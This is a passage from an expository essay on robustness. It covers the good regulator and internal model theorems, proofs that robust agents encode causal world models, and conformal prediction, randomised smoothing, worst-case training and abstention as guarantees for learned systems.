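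A similar comparison for safety margins would have to include the structures that survived and record which of them ever needed their margin. The Brooklyn Bridge would count as one that did, but nobody knows this about most structures.

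## Must a robust system contain a model of its surroundings?

Engineers who understood wind could have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge without building a representation of wind into it. Some systems do contain a model of their surroundings, such as thermostats that store how long a house takes to warm up. Several theorems published since 1970 seem to show that any system that copes well enough with its surroundings must contain a model of them. If so, robustness would require a kind of understanding, though it might be in the machine rather than in its designers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite view in 1991, as Richens, Abel and colleagues recount in *General agents contain world models* (2025). He proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need a representation of it.

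### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that acts to control an outcome, such as an airport control tower or a hunter aiming at a pheasant. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that building a good regulator requires making a model of what it regulates. They added that the brain, as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

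Their proof is about something narrower. Let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's action and Z the outcome, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more varied. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator makes H(Z) smaller.

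Suppose half of all days are cold, and a room reaches 20°C without help on the other days. On cold days a regulator tosses a coin to decide whether to turn on a heater. The room reaches 20°C with the heater on and 10°C with it off. It is therefore at 20°C on 75% of days, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits (using logarithms to base 2). If the regulator always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero. In general, if a regulator varies its action at random in the same state and gets different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore gets only one outcome in each state. It may still vary between actions that lead to the same outcome, but this doesn't lower the entropy, and the simplest optimal regulator takes only one action in each state. The whole theorem is that this regulator's action is a function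 of the system's state, R = h(S).

Conant and Ashby count any regulator of this kind as a model of the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says their paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". The proof assumes that the regulator receives the exact state S, so the regulator never has to work out the system's variables or structure from partial information, which is what people usually mean by modelling. A device that copied its input to its output would count as a model, however complicated the system. Richens and colleagues point out that h can even be a constant. If heating were the best action in every state, a heater that was always on would count as a model of the weather.

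In 2016 the mathematician John Baez also questioned the proof. The word "every" in the title is wrong too, as Conant and Ashby admitted in the paper. Some regulators do just as well without being models, although they dismissed these as unnecessarily complex. They also conceded that "model" can be defined in so many ways that a suitable definition could make almost any such claim true. And entropy doesn't measure whether the outcome is desirable, so a regulator that holds a bedroom at 60°C every day counts as optimal.

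The title has had more influence than the proof. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* lists works in neuroscience, psychology and robotics that rely on this theorem or a related one. One, an advice paper for new robotics students, cites both theorems to show that anything that learns the best way to act also learns a model.

Wentworth proved a repaired version that comes closer to this. Suppose a forecaster reads her instruments in the morning, writes the shortest note she can and forgets the readings. In the afternoon somebody asks her for a decision, which she must base on the note alone. If people only ever ask whether to carry an umbrella, the note can be a single "yes" or "no". But if farmers, pilots and sailors may all ask, and any difference in the chances of tomorrow's weather would change the best answer to at least one possible question, the note has to record all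 of those chances. Wentworth's theorem has the same four conditions. The regulator must decide as well as possible, keep early information for later use and store as little as possible, and the later tasks must be varied enough. The stored information must then be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states, given the evidence. That is a model in the ordinary sense, and the regulator needs it because the later task isn't known in advance.

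### Integral control

Conant and Ashby concentrated on regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance, because a regulator that reacts only to errors has to wait for an error. For example, a cow generates heat when its blood cools, but nerves in its skin usually detect cold air and start the heating before its blood cools. Most industrial controllers react to errors, however, and often remove them completely.

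Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the best-known result about such controllers, the internal model principle, in the 1970s. It applies to linear systems whose rules don't change over time. In a linear system, doubling the inputs doubles the response. The principle, as Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues state it in *Regulation without calibration* (2025), is that a feedback controller can regulate an uncertain machine exactly only if the controller includes a model of the outside signals it has to follow or cancel.

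Suppose a controller must hold the pressure in a water pipe at a set value. Let

y = b(u + d),

where y is the error in the pressure, u is the flow that the controller adds, d is a disturbance, such as a change in how much water the neighbours use, and b is how strongly the pressure responds to the flow. Nobody knows b, except that it is positive. The controller changes u at the rate

du/dt = −ky,

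where k is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The flow falls while the pressure is too high and rises while it is too low. Engineers call this integral control, because u adds up all the past errors.

If d is constant, then dy/dt = −bky, so the error shrinks exponentially to zero, and b affects only how fast. With k = 0.5, the error falls by 63% every second if b is 2, and by 63% every ten seconds if b is 0.2.

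If the disturbance rises steadily at a rate v, then dy/dt = b(v − ky), and the error settles at v/k. A larger k makes it smaller but never zero. To remove it, the engineer has to add a second integrator, which keeps a running total z of the error and feeds that back too:

dz/dt = y, and du/dt = −ky − mz,

where m is another positive number. The system now settles with z = v/m and no error, again for any positive b.

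The model in these controllers is easy to miss. When the error is zero, the controller with one integrator holds u steady, so it can produce any constant signal, including the one that exactly cancels d. With two integrators, it can produce any steadily rising or falling signal. The controller therefore needs to model the kind of disturbance, but not its size or cause, and it doesn't need an exact model of the pipe. Sepulchre and colleagues note that integral control needs no calibration, and describe it as the reason most industrial controllers exist.

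To choose a safe k, the engineer still needs to know roughly how large b and the delay in the pipe's response could be. If the pressure responds to the controller only after a delay, the errors grow instead of shrinking once bk multiplied by the delay exceeds π/2, or about 1.6.

Calibration also matters a great deal for more complicated disturbances. Suppose a pump makes the pressure ripple at a frequency ω₀. A controller that follows

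d²u/dt² + ω₀²u = −k dy/dt

removes the ripple completely, because when the error is zero, u can go on oscillating at ω₀ without help. But if bk is a fifth of ω₀ and the pump runs 1% fast, about 10% of the ripple remains. If it runs 5% fast, 44% remains. Sepulchre and colleagues consider such exact matching unrealistic in practice, and they warn that controllers which adjust their own models have tended to lose robustness in exchange. They suggest lowering the goal, for example by controlling when a pendulum passes the vertical and not its whole path, though they have no general theory of how to do this.

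Wonham later developed a more abstract version of the principle that isn't limited to linear systems. It defines a model more strictly than Conant and Ashby do. As Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) formulate the definition in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, a model is a simplified system that keeps in step with the original. A 24-hour clock is a model of the Earth's rotation in this sense, because letting the Earth turn for an hour and then reading the time from its position gives the same result as reading the time first and then advancing the clock by an hour.

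*The Internal Model Principle*, a plain-language explanation, sets out two strong assumptions behind this version. First, while the whole system stays in its desired states, the controller's next state must depend only on its present state. Second, it must be possible to work out the whole system's starting state by watching the controller for long enough. Under the first assumption, the controller's present state determines its whole future. Under the second, that future is enough to identify the present state of the whole system, so the controller's present state is enough to identify it too.

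The explanation defends the second assumption by treating two states of the surroundings as different only if they eventually make the controller behave differently. On that reading, the controller models only the differences it reacts to, so the principle gives no reason to expect a pressure controller to represent the neighbours, the pump or the weather.

### Recovering a causal model from decisions

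An integral controller can cope with one kind of disturbance, but people want an artificial intelligence (AI) system to cope with many. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned to do well under a wide range of distribution shifts. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them.

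A causal model has arrows from causes to their effects and gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. Unlike a table of correlations, it predicts what will happen if someone intervenes. A factory's records might show that broken fans and overheated machines often occur together, without showing whether broken fans make machines overheat or overheating breaks the fans. Repairing the fans will keep the machines cool only if broken fans cause the overheating.

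In Richens and Everitt's setting, the agent observes some facts about its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. The decision does not affect anything else that the score depends on, so the setting covers diagnosis and prediction but not driving a car. The agent's regret, δ, is the best possible average score minus its own average score.

The shifts are "local interventions", which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables. Examples include fixing a variable at one value, adding 3 to it, or swapping yes and no. A mixture applies each of several interventions with some probability. The agent is told which change has happened but cannot retrain. Telling the agent makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that can cope with unannounced shifts can also cope with announced ones.

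Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has no regret under any mixture of local interventions, an observer who knows the scoring rule can work out the causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model covers every variable that influences the score, including those the agent never observes.

A small example shows how this is possible. A program predicts whether a machine will overheat, and it scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The machine overheats with a probability p that the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the program that somebody will overheat the machine on purpose with probability q, and will otherwise leave it alone. The chance of overheating is then

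q + (1 − q)p,

and a program with no regret changes its answer from "no" to "yes" when this passes ½. If the observer raises q gradually and the answer changes at 0.375, p must be 0.2. The observer then asks the same questions about a machine whose fan somebody has deliberately broken. If the answer now changes at q = 1/6, the chance of overheating with a broken fan is 0.4. Breaking the fan makes overheating more likely, so the fan is a cause. If overheating broke the fans and not the reverse, breaking a fan on purpose would have made no difference.

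An observer learns less from an agent with some regret. If the program may lose up to 0.05 points on average, its answer could change at any q from about 0.34 to 0.41, so the observer's estimate of p could fall between 0.16 and 0.24. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and that the observer may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret.

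The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on the environment, since an agent whose best answer is always "yes" reveals nothing about its surroundings. It also has exceptions in finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average, and so may never affect the best decision. These exceptions are vanishingly rare among possible environments, so the theorem covers "almost all" of them.

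To demonstrate the method, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They recovered causal models from simulated decisions and measured the errors at different levels of regret. The experiment checks that the method works in very small environments, but it gives little evidence of how practical the method would be for an agent with thousands of variables.

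The theorem also limits what training can achieve. If the factory's records contain only the correlation between fans and overheating, and nobody can assume anything more about the causes, developers cannot tell from the records which causes which. No training method can then guarantee low regret under all these shifts, because an observer could use the resulting agent to work out the direction of causation.

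### Agents with long-term goals

Richens and colleagues proved a similar theorem for agents that change their surroundings, such as one that drives a car or runs an errand. They assume the environment has a finite number of states and the agent can always get from any state to any other. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then the hall, or a choice between several sequences. A goal with n steps has depth n.

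Let the agent's chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate each probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

An observer can estimate how likely a robot's action is to succeed by offering the robot choices. Suppose the robot steps forward successfully on a slippery floor with probability P. Before making 100 attempts, it must press a red button, which sets it the goal of succeeding at most k times, or a blue button, which sets it the goal of succeeding more than k times. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the observer raises k and the robot switches from blue to red at about 20, then P is about 0.2.

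For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.08 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on every goal up to depth 501 must encode P to within 0.08.

Short-sighted agents, whose goals must be achieved immediately after the first action, are different. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot use such an agent's policy to put any useful limits on the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. The agent can choose the action most likely to work without any record of how likely it is to work.

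Experiments tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The method therefore seems to work without the competence at every goal that the theorem assumes, at least in a small environment.

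The two theorems concern different abilities. An agent that can pursue new goals in a fixed environment must encode the probability of each next state, but if two things in that state change together, it need not encode which one causes the other. An agent that can cope with changes to the environment must encode this causal direction, so Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new surroundings takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

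Their proof assumed that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions. An agent that randomises still reveals the probabilities, though less precisely, as long as δ is below ½. The limit is ½ because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choice reveals nothing about the floor. Cifuentes also showed that the observer can use simpler goals, each a choice between only two sequences.

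The extension to partial observation is less convincing than the paper's title suggests. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that such an agent has unlimited time, so it can complete the goals in the proof by wandering at random after its first action, and only its first choice depends on the probabilities. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, a perfect agent might not need to encode the environment at all. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Most real tasks have deadlines, and people usually judge success by what they can see.

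### What it takes to "contain" a model

The theorems about agents apply only to those that succeed over a huge range of shifts or goals. A thermostat that keeps one room warm and a program that sorts photographs from one camera work over much narrower ranges, so the theorems do not imply that either contains a causal model. Both may still be robust in Freiesleben and Grote's sense, which requires only acceptable performance over a stated domain.

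Where the theorems do apply, "contain" means only that an observer could recover the model by asking enough questions. Similarly, a patient reader could reconstruct much of a country's road map from a book that lists the quickest route between every pair of towns, even though no page has a map on it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan.

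An observer also can't use the recovered model to prove that an agent is robust, because the estimates are trustworthy only if the agent has low regret. Putting the same questions to a program that guesses badly will produce a wrong model. The method is better at finding faults. If the overheating program's answers imply that p is 0.02, and good records show that it is 0.2, the program must do badly under some shift.

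A wider definition of "model" would also include the thermostat. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many simple artificial creatures do their tasks with no apparent model. They call a system a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of the system and its surroundings that the two never leave once they enter it. For each state of the system, an observer can list the states of the surroundings that accompany it in this set and treat the list as the system's belief. While a thermostat has the heating on, for example, its "belief" might be that the room is between 19°C and 21°C. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the system senses, so every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model.

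An example from Virgo and colleagues shows how little it can mean for a system to have a model. A doorstop holds a door open, so it is a good regulator. It has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes, however the door rattles. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects is at the other extreme, because the detective's beliefs change to reflect each clue. They say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system, and that another observer might choose a different one. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model. Brooks could accept Virgo and colleagues' theorem without giving up much of his own position.

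### A model that its designers have not seen

Under the heading "No competence without understanding", Richens and Everitt draw the larger conclusion that robust control is impossible without "understanding". They mean that if a controller is capable and robust enough, people can always extract a causal model of whatever it controls. They worry that AI systems let people control things they don't understand, such as the hot plasma in a fusion reactor, and they offer their theorem as a possible remedy.

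But a model inside a system does not give its designers any understanding. Richens and Everitt cite AlphaFold, an AI system from their own company, Google DeepMind. It accurately predicts how proteins fold, but other researchers found that it had not improved understanding of the underlying biochemistry. Conversely, an engineer can understand everything about an integral controller, including how it fails when the pressure responds too slowly, although the controller contains almost no model of its surroundings.

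Extracting the model would help, but the model describes the surroundings, while a designer's understanding is about the system itself. The observer who queried the overheating program learned that broken fans cause overheating, which might help a designer who had never suspected the fans. The answers would not show what the program does when a sensor comes loose or its memory fills up, unless the observer had also asked about those changes.

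The model might also be too large for anyone to use. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities, and the observer has to estimate each one from a series of questions about long goals. Richens and colleagues leave methods that work on a larger scale to future research.

Even an observer who could ask unlimited questions could miss something, because the observer has to decide what to ask about. Both theorems begin with a list of variables or states, and the observer uses the answers to fill in the arrows and probabilities. Someone who asks what happens when a fan breaks already knows that the machine has a fan and that it might matter. At Tacoma, an observer who thought only of traffic and steady wind would have asked only about those.

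## What can be guaranteed about a learned system nobody can explain?

Developers who can't explain a learned system can still try to limit the harm it does, much as bridge builders use safety factors against loads they have not foreseen. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, took four safety practices from engineering and looked for a counterpart to each:

- Engineers remove hazards. Developers can use models that people are able to interpret, and leave out inputs that don't cause the outcome.
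- Engineers add spare strength. Developers can train a model for the worst of several possible conditions as well as for the average.
- Engineers make systems fail safely. Developers can let a model decline to answer, so that a person decides instead.
- Engineers add procedures such as audits and posted warnings. Developers can design software that steers users away from mistakes, and publish code and data so that outsiders can look for hazards.

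Varshney therefore counts an interpretable model as inherently safe design, like an airship without hydrogen. People who can read a model's rule can find and remove a quirk it picked up in training, such as the link between grass and cows. This may lower the model's score on ordinary tests, which Varshney accepts. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that explaining a complex model after training does not count as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

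That leaves the other three practices for large neural networks. Varshney thinks they need something beyond ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on data like the training data. A website that chooses headlines can rely on an average over billions of clicks, but a hospital may use a model on only a handful of patients, without knowing whether they resemble those in the training data.

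### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered the method in the early 2000s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the most common procedure.

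Suppose a model looks at photographs of skin and gives a probability for each possible diagnosis. Its developers collect 99 cases with known diagnoses that were not used in training. They score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct diagnosis, so a worse prediction gets a higher score. They take the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new patient, they score every possible diagnosis in the same way and report the set of those that score no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient whose photograph gets 55% for a harmless mole, 35% for melanoma and 10% for a wart receives the set "mole or melanoma".

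In general, with n calibration cases and an error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof based on ranks. If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the other 99, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. It falls in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and the set then contains the right diagnosis.

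The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or how well it performs. A model that assigned probabilities at random would also reach 90%, but only because its sets would contain about nine tenths of all possible diagnoses. A good model meets the same guarantee with small sets.

The 90% is also an average over the sets of calibration cases that the developers might have collected. With 99 cases, the true figure varies from one calibrated system to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps the true figure between 88% and 92%.

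The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. If the clinic buys a different camera after calibration, the new patient's case is not exchangeable with the other 99, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Patients the average leaves out

Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across patients. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B have exactly 90% coverage. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports a milder version in a standard collection of skin images, where the sets met the coverage target overall but exceeded it for ordinary moles and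 fell short of it for melanomas.

Developers can repair this by calibrating each group or each diagnosis separately, if they have thought of the group and have enough cases from it. For 90% coverage they need at least nine cases. With eight, k is still 9, but there is no ninth score, so the set has to include every possible answer. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) applied a more elaborate repair to predictions about Alzheimer's disease. It brought every high-risk group up to the target except the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases, and some small overlaps between groups. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) points out that better coverage for small groups often comes with much larger sets. Nobody can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual patient from a limited sample without strong assumptions.

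### Data that drift

Several versions of the method relax the exchangeability assumption. Suppose half the calibration scans come from infants and half from adults, but 95% of the hospital's patients are adults. Developers can multiply the weight of each adult case by 1.9 and each infant case by 0.1 before finding the threshold. This restores the guarantee if they know the new proportions and the link between scans and diseases has not changed.

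If conditions drift in an unknown way, developers can give more weight to recent cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the damage. For independent cases,

loss of coverage ≤ 2 × (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + wₙεₙ),

where wᵢ is the share of the weight on case i, and εᵢ is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event had then and has now. If 99 cases carry equal weight and every ε is 0.05, coverage could fall by about 10 points, from 90% to 80%. On Australian electricity data, the standard method stayed far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted version kept close to it. But nobody knows the ε values exactly, so developers have to judge how fast the world is changing.

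In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès widen the prediction sets after each miss and narrow them slightly after each success. Over a long enough period, this method reaches the chosen coverage on any sequence of data, whatever their source. However, it needs the right answer soon after each prediction, and its guarantee is weak because it concerns only long-run frequency. A forecaster who lists every possible outcome on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth also achieves 90% coverage.

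### Conformal methods for language models

Conformal prediction suits language models because it needs only their outputs, and some versions work on commercial models whose probabilities users can't see. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applied a version while models were still reasoning, and measured coverage close to every target from 75% to 95%.

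Small changes in how people run a model can undo such results. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions. It varied only the models' numerical precision and their temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads probability over the answers. Operators often change precision to save memory and temperature to suit users. On one benchmark with a 90% target, coverage was 90.2% when the model was calibrated and used with the same settings. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%, although the questions and the trained model were the same.

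The worst failures came at low temperatures. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on one answer, so when that answer is wrong, the right one scores far worse than it did in calibration. On other models and benchmarks, the same mismatch did little harm or even raised coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser show that developers can restore the guarantee by calibrating under each setting on a list and using the largest threshold, but this makes the prediction sets larger and covers only the listed settings. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that coverage can also fall when a model calibrated on its own then reads other models' wrong answers.

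Guarantees are harder to give for free text than for multiple choice because nobody can list all the possible answers. One approach samples several answers and keeps those whose plausibility score passes a threshold. If none of the samples is right for 15% of questions, no threshold can ensure that the kept answers include a right one for 90% of questions. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) therefore offers its guarantee only above a minimum error rate.

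Another approach splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those below a calibrated threshold. This guarantees that all the remaining claims are true in a chosen share of answers, such as 90%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that had reference documents to consult. An answer with every claim deleted counts as fully true, and at strict settings the filter often left little or nothing of use. The guarantee also failed when the questions differed from the calibration data. Small specialised checkers scored the claims at least as well as large language models did, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

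### Randomised smoothing

Exchangeability does not hold when an opponent picks cases to defeat the model. Such an opponent can usually make a network misclassify a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Randomised smoothing protects against such alterations. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

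Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common class under noise, and p₂ that of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve probability Φ. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, so R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

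The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. In this example, a change of size 0.5 can lower the winning answer's probability from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of size 1 can lower it to 63%. A change of size 1.16 could lower it to 50%, and the answer might then flip.

The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier classifies noisy images well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for three earlier versions of smoothing on small photographs in ten classes. At a small radius, classifiers trained without noise gave a correct and certified answer for 10% to 13% of images, about as good as guessing, compared with 56% to 70% for those trained with noise. Developers can therefore retrain the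 classifier on noisy images, or keep it unchanged and first run each noisy copy through a second program that removes most of the noise.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, and the sampling leaves a small chance, typically below 0.1%, of certifying an image wrongly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reduces the computation nearly tenfold. *LipNeXt* instead builds networks whose output cannot change faster than a set rate as the input changes, which gives certainty without sampling, and has scaled this to models with billions of parameters. However, developers have to design such a network for the purpose, so this method, unlike smoothing, cannot treat the network as a closed box.

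A radius of 1.16 excludes even some changes that nobody would notice. A colour photograph in these tests is commonly 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and brightening every number by one step out of 255 is a change of size 1.5. The classifier may well handle the brighter image correctly, but the certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate also doesn't cover fog or a cow on a beach. Researchers have extended smoothing to rotations and some other changes, one kind at a time.

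A small change can also matter. Brightening ten pixels of an X-ray by 80 steps is a change of size 1, so a certified classifier must give the same answer with or without it. This is useful when an attacker has altered the pixels, but it is a mistake if the brighter pixels show a small tumour.

Text presents a further problem because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly by adding noise. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) avoided this by adding noise to numerical data about network traffic before a system based on a language model classified the data. The system resisted simulated attacks up to 30 percentage points better than its certificates required, though part of that gap comes from counting the two figures differently. This result falls short of certifying a chatbot's answers to arbitrary questions.

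### Training for the worst cases

Varshney's counterpart to the safety factor is training that prepares a model for bad conditions. In distributionally robust optimisation, developers choose a set of possible future conditions and look for the model with the lowest average loss under the worst of them. This changes the model without requiring anyone to explain it.

One way to define the set is with conditional value at risk, the average loss over a given share of the worst cases. Suppose ten hospitals each treat a tenth of all patients. Model A makes 1 serious error per 1,000 patients at nine of them and 11 at the tenth. Model B makes 3 at every hospital. Model A has the better average, 2 against 3, so ordinary training would favour it. But over the worst 20% of hospitals, or two of the ten, model A averages 6 errors and model B averages 3.

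At a level of 20%, the same figure of 6 is also the worst average model A could have if patients shifted between hospitals, as long as no hospital's share rose above five times its present value. In the worst case, half of all patients would go to the tenth hospital. This guarantee assumes error rates within each hospital stay the same, and it does not cover an eleventh hospital that differs from the other ten.

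A hospital can also have a high error rate because its cases are unpredictable, and training for it then reduces accuracy elsewhere with no benefit. To avoid this, Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, separates random scatter from consistent error and applies the worst-case average only to the consistent part. In one of his examples, 90% of the data come from shifts of size 1 in one direction and 10% from shifts of size 3 in another. An earlier method could cover the rare shifts only by protecting against size 3 in both directions, which reduced accuracy on the common cases. Londschien's method covers them without adding that protection in the common direction. His worst-case guarantee is exact, but he proves it for data that follow a linear model, which is much simpler than the text a language model learns from.

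Developers still have to decide how large the set of conditions should be. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derived a limit on the extra loss in new conditions. One part of this limit shrinks as the set expands towards the real conditions, while another grows because the model is also preparing for conditions that won't occur. Li and colleagues found that the method does well when people know how big a shift will be but not its direction. If they know the direction but badly underestimate the size, for example when demand for a product rises much more than they expected, a rival method that limits how fast losses grow can do better. Li and colleagues also note that reliable learning is generally impossible without any information about the shift.

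The worst losses are also hard to estimate, because they depend on rare outcomes. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) therefore use a range of plausible probabilities and prepare for the worst of them. The range widens where the training data contain few similar cases. In their experiments, including some under distribution shift, this method avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance.

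### Passing hard cases to a person

A system that can abstain, like a tinkerer who can discard bad results, depends on recognising which results are bad. Suppose a model gets 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and the 300 answers it is least confident about are passed to a person. If those 300 include 80 of the errors, only 20 of the remaining 700 answers are wrong, or about 3%. If the model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 300 include about 30 errors, and the error rate on the rest stays at about 10%.

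Developers can calibrate the cut-off much as they would a conformal threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does this for language models that either give one answer or abstain, and controls the error rate among the answers they give. The guarantee again holds only if new questions are like the calibration questions.

Abstention is least dependable on unfamiliar cases, where people most want it. Classifiers tend to have low confidence near the boundary between two classes. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this is informative where training examples are plentiful, but where there are none, the boundary's position depends on the method rather than on data, so distance from it means little. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, likewise warn that a network's own probabilities are not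 guaranteed to predict its failures. Varshney advises sending every case with a rare combination of features to a person, however high the model's confidence.

A conformal test can flag unfamiliar cases, but it guarantees only a limit on false alarms, for example that it flags no more than 10% of normal cases. How many unfamiliar cases it catches depends on whether the developers chose a score that responds to the way those cases differ from normal ones.

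The person also needs time to decide. A radiologist can look at a scan the next day, but when a car's model is uncertain at high speed, there are only milliseconds to respond, and Varshney and Alemzadeh see automatic stopping as the only option.

### Assumptions about the world

None of these methods requires an explanation of the model, but each requires someone to justify an assumption about the conditions in which the model will be used. Depending on the method, new patients must resemble the calibration patients, attackers must make only small changes to pixels, or future conditions must fall within the chosen set. Statistical tests on past data can detect drift and so show that an assumption has already failed, but they can't show that it will hold next year. A clinic manager who knows that a new camera is on order may be better able to judge that than the engineer who trained the network.

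However, knowing the surroundings is not always enough. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, the guarantee failed because of a setting on the model, even though the questions never changed. Their remedy, calibrating under every setting, works only if someone knows which settings affect the model's probabilities.

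## How much does a good test record prove?

People often trust a machine they can't explain if it has worked every time so far. Lift passengers who reason this way are usually right, but NASA's managers were wrong to reason this way about *Challenger*'s O-rings. A record is better evidence the longer it is and the more closely past conditions resemble future ones.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

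Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n.

A program that answers 300 questions without a mistake may still get 1 in 100 wrong. If its error rate were any higher than that, it would have had less than a 5% chance of answering all 300 correctly.

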